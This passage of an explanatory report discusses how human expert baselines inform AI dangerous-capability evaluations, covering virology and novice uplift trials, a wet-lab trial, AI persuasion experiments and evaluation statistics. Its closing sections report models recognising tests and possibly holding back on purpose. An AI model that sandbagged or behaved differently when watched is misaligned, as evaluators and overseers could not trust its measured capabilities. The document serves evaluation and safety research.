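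A score can also cover a different set of questions from the baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the 107 questions that need no images and warns readers not to treat them as results for the whole test. Comparing them with the experts' 22.2% would therefore be a mistake unless someone recalculated the experts' score on the same 107 questions.

The first link is solid because several generations of models have led by a wide margin. The second is weaker because troubleshooting an experiment that a virologist has described in technical terms is only part of the work, and a model could excel at it yet give bad advice on another step. The largest laboratory trial provides evidence that this happened.

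### Trials with novices

A model's uplift is the improvement it gives people over the tools they already have. Zhang and colleagues measured uplift on written and computer-based tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy worked on the virology test and other question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without them. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds did coding tasks.

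Novices with models scored 27.7% on the virology questions, compared with 22.2% for the experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts picked for their potential use in weapons, they scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices without models. They did worse than the experts on a molecular biology test, scoring 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%, although the best model alone scored 49.2%. Access to a model that can answer correctly evidently doesn't ensure that novices will get the correct answer from it and believe it.

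Ten novices is a very small sample, and they knew when they had a model's help. They also had ample time, while the experts had half an hour at most, so the novices' lead over the experts may partly reflect the extra time. The difference between novices with and without models is more convincing because the same people worked under both conditions.

Answering questions is still very different from handling cells and reagents. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from three companies, with the models' safety filters switched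 off. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The group with models got further in 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and pooling all the tasks gave a typical uplift of 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of the time probably helped a little and almost certainly did not triple novices' chances.

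The trial can't exclude a moderate effect on the whole sequence. The team chose the sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Many people took the result to mean that hands-on skill was the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before joining them. In the original analysis, 56 participants with models had requested the right pieces and only 12 (21%) went on to succeed, which makes the laboratory work look like the bottleneck.

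Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models' advice was often wrong on a step that required only a computer. People who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is an upper estimate of the share of the others who would have succeeded with good advice.

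In this trial, the argument failed partly because its second link did not hold. The participants had access to models that beat virologists on a test, but those models lacked some of the knowledge the work required, or could not produce it when a novice asked a vague question. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

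Evidence on newer models comes mainly from written work. In Anthropic's virology trial (*Section 2*), average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants helped by Mythos Preview still made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Opus 4.6. If one critical failure is enough to ruin an experiment, as the name suggests, most of these plans would not have worked, regardless of their average scores.

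Uplift figures from different studies are less comparable than they look. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates trials since 2023 and lists uplift of 4.16-fold for Zhang and colleagues' novices and 2.53-fold in a trial of Claude Opus 4. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, whereas accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%. The 1.42 from the laboratory is a ratio of success rates on physical tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends separate figures for each kind of user and for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure.

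### From helping a novice to making harm likelier

No experiment can test the fourth link directly, so it depends on forecasts and on arguments about who might attempt an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records what a future trial would imply. These forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, for example from 1% to 2% a year. They seem to have thought that much of the risk does not depend on novices' laboratory skills, but doubling the chance of an outbreak would still be very serious.

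The laboratory trial left out some of the real obstacles, because Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks instead of one continuous project. On the other hand, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is poor protection, since the simplest misuse of biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, failing to complete a difficult sequence of tasks is weak evidence that someone couldn't cause harm by the easiest route.

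Novices are only one group of concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that insiders can get around controls that would stop an outsider. A state laboratory might gain proportionally less from a model than a novice would, but a small gain could matter more there. METR expects trials with expert teams to be considerably harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define.

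### What STREAM asks developers to report

Readers can follow this kind of argument only if developers explain where their expert scores come from. The table lists what STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires of reports with and without a human baseline.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| **With a human baseline** | | |
| People | Their number and qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
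| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |
| **Without a human baseline** | | |
| Reason | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as estimated costs |
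| Alternative | Another way to interpret the score | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The developer's own report must describe the people in the human baseline, even if another organisation collected it. The developer must also disclose likely sources of bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group. STREAM also asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and how much time staff had to consider the results before release.

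A developer can meet all these requirements with a weak test, because STREAM grades the reporting and not the evaluation.

### Persuasion: experts and real outcomes

An evaluator can shorten the argument by measuring the outcome of concern directly, which would be unethical in biology but is feasible for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

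In the first three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | Models' lead |
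|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

These are unusually strong human baselines. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at points in their own past conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average.

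The lead disappeared when the researchers made the model write at human speed and length. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted model wrote 294 words almost at once. The restricted model and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, to within about 1.7 points either way. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the unrestricted model's lead to the number of factual claims it made, which averaged about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted model. Claims were associated with persuasion even when they were inaccurate.

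The restricted model is a better match for studying skill with words, but the unrestricted one is more relevant for judging danger, because nobody running an influence campaign will slow the model down to match human debaters.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). The paper's headline ratio of "more than 3x" is less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' own effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

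Even this result does not show how much harm the models could do in practice. Participants were paid to take part, and conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes, which few political advertisers could count on. When researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The study shows that models beat experts at persuasion by text, but their effect on an election would depend on how many people talk to them and how often.

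### Where averages mislead

An average score describes a typical attempt, but someone who wants to cause harm may need only one success. With a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

over 100 attempts, and it passes 50% at the 35th. A model that fails 98% of the time sounds safe beside an expert who fails 40% of the time, but the expert can't make 100 attempts before lunch.

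The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success, and an evaluator should check both assumptions. If the 2% comes from a model that always solves the same 2 tasks in 100 and never solves the others, retrying one of the other 98 will not help. Recognising a success is easier in some domains than in others. An attacker who runs a program to break into a computer can see at once whether it worked, so failed attempts waste little time. A faulty laboratory protocol may take weeks to fail, and the person following it may never find out why.

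Evaluators should therefore report how often the model succeeds at each task over repeated runs, as well as the overall average. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and maximum scores to usually be the most informative, since a single dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones. A report that gives the maximum also needs to state the number of runs.

Averages also hide differences between topics. Suppose a four-option test has 200 questions, ten of which concern a dangerous technique. A model that knows all ten and guesses the rest will score about 29% on average, which is only 1.2 standard errors above chance. Someone who saw only the overall score could conclude that the model was guessing on every question. But it answered all ten dangerous questions correctly, which a guesser would do about once in a million tries.

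Evaluators have to choose such subsets before seeing the results. If they divide the 200 questions into 20 topics of ten, a model that guesses every answer will get six or more right on at least one topic about a third of the time, and will then appear worryingly capable in that topic.

Some dangerous tasks require two abilities at once. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that assemble correctly or ones that evade the screening that DNA suppliers use, but could not reliably design sequences that do both. Scoring the two requirements separately and averaging the scores would make the model look much closer to a working design than it was.

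### Matching people is a weak standard for safe behaviour

Matching human experts is a meaningful milestone for a capability. It is a much weaker standard for judging whether a model is honest, refuses dangerous requests, or avoids harmful mistakes.

One reason is that a model can handle far more cases than a person. Suppose a careful professional gives seriously harmful advice once in 10,000 cases. At 20 cases a day, that is about once every two working years. A model with the same error rate that handles ten million cases a day will do it 1,000 times a day. The total number of errors would stay the same if the model only replaced professionals on cases they would have handled anyway, but cheap advice also attracts many cases that no professional would have seen.

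Another problem with the reply is that copies of a model share their mistakes. If two pharmacists check every prescription and each independently misses 1% of the dangerous ones, both will miss only about one dangerous prescription in 10,000. If a model misses 1% and a second copy that tends to make the same mistakes checks its work, the pair may still miss close to 1%. A prompt that defeats one copy is also likely to work on the others, whereas a swindler who fools one bank clerk has to start again with the next. One advantage of shared mistakes is that a developer who finds one can correct it in every copy at once.

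Tests of safe behaviour often lack a meaningful chance level too. Nobody can say how often a random guesser would lie in an open conversation. On a refusal test, it is more useful to compare the model with a program that always gives the same response. A program that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful requests but is useless, so evaluators have to report a model's scores on harmful and harmless requests together.

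The Opus 5.5 system card shows why evaluators need to measure both how often a model helps with legitimate requests and how often it refuses malicious ones. In agent tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. A model that agreed to more requests of every kind would produce both results, so the first result alone is not enough to show good judgement.

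The target may also be stricter than anything people achieve. Most people tell small lies, and a developer may reasonably want a model that tells none. For requests about weapons, the human average is of very little use as a reference point, because most people could not provide the help even if they wanted to.

Strict targets require far more testing than a human baseline could provide. If a model behaves well in *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A clean record on 200 items is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials that resemble real use. Dividing the number of failures society could tolerate in a year by the expected number of uses gives a more sensible starting point for a target than the human rate.

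### What a low score leaves open

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to get without some ability, unless the model has memorised the answers or found a shortcut. A low score has more possible explanations, including that the evaluator failed to bring out the model's full ability. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented report, a model averages 47.3% in the standard setup, far below the experts' 62%. With better supporting software, more time and the best of five answers, it reaches 63.7%, although the experts did not get five tries. A determined user could make the same changes, so the second figure is more relevant to safety.

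A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's behaviour audits, which use readings of a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's scoring linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

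Finally, a model might hold back on purpose. A score well below chance can reveal this, but a model that answers at random will look as if it doesn't know the answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. It lists both possibilities among the limitations of its argument that misalignment risk is low. An evaluator who relies on a low score therefore needs evidence that the model was trying to answer correctly.

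### Why expert baselines are still worth collecting

Mythos Preview's 57.4% on the virology test is more than twice what virologists achieved, but without their score, readers used to school exams might take it for a bare pass. The Beam report similarly warns that a score as low as 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test exceeds that of the median expert answering questions in their own field.

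Expert scores also don't change as models improve, which makes them a better fixed point than last year's model, and they can be ready before a release. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and the virology test at roughly $0.4 million, but considers a shortage of skilled people to run trials a bigger barrier than cost. Trials are also slow. Four people worked on the laboratory trial for more than a year, and companies released four leading models during the eight weeks participants spent in the laboratory. Once a benchmark is finished, an evaluator can run it on each new model in the days before release.

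METR therefore suggests running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between, with each trial used to judge how far the benchmark scores can be trusted. This works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, so a worrying trial result would come too late for the developer to tighten them.

If a model scores far below the experts even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, that is still decent evidence that it can't help a novice much on that subject. If it scores above them, evaluators have a reason to run a trial and to have safeguards ready in case the trial finds a large effect. Once every new model beats the experts, the baseline no longer helps evaluators decide which models need a trial and safeguards, so they have to recruit better specialists or set harder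 problems.
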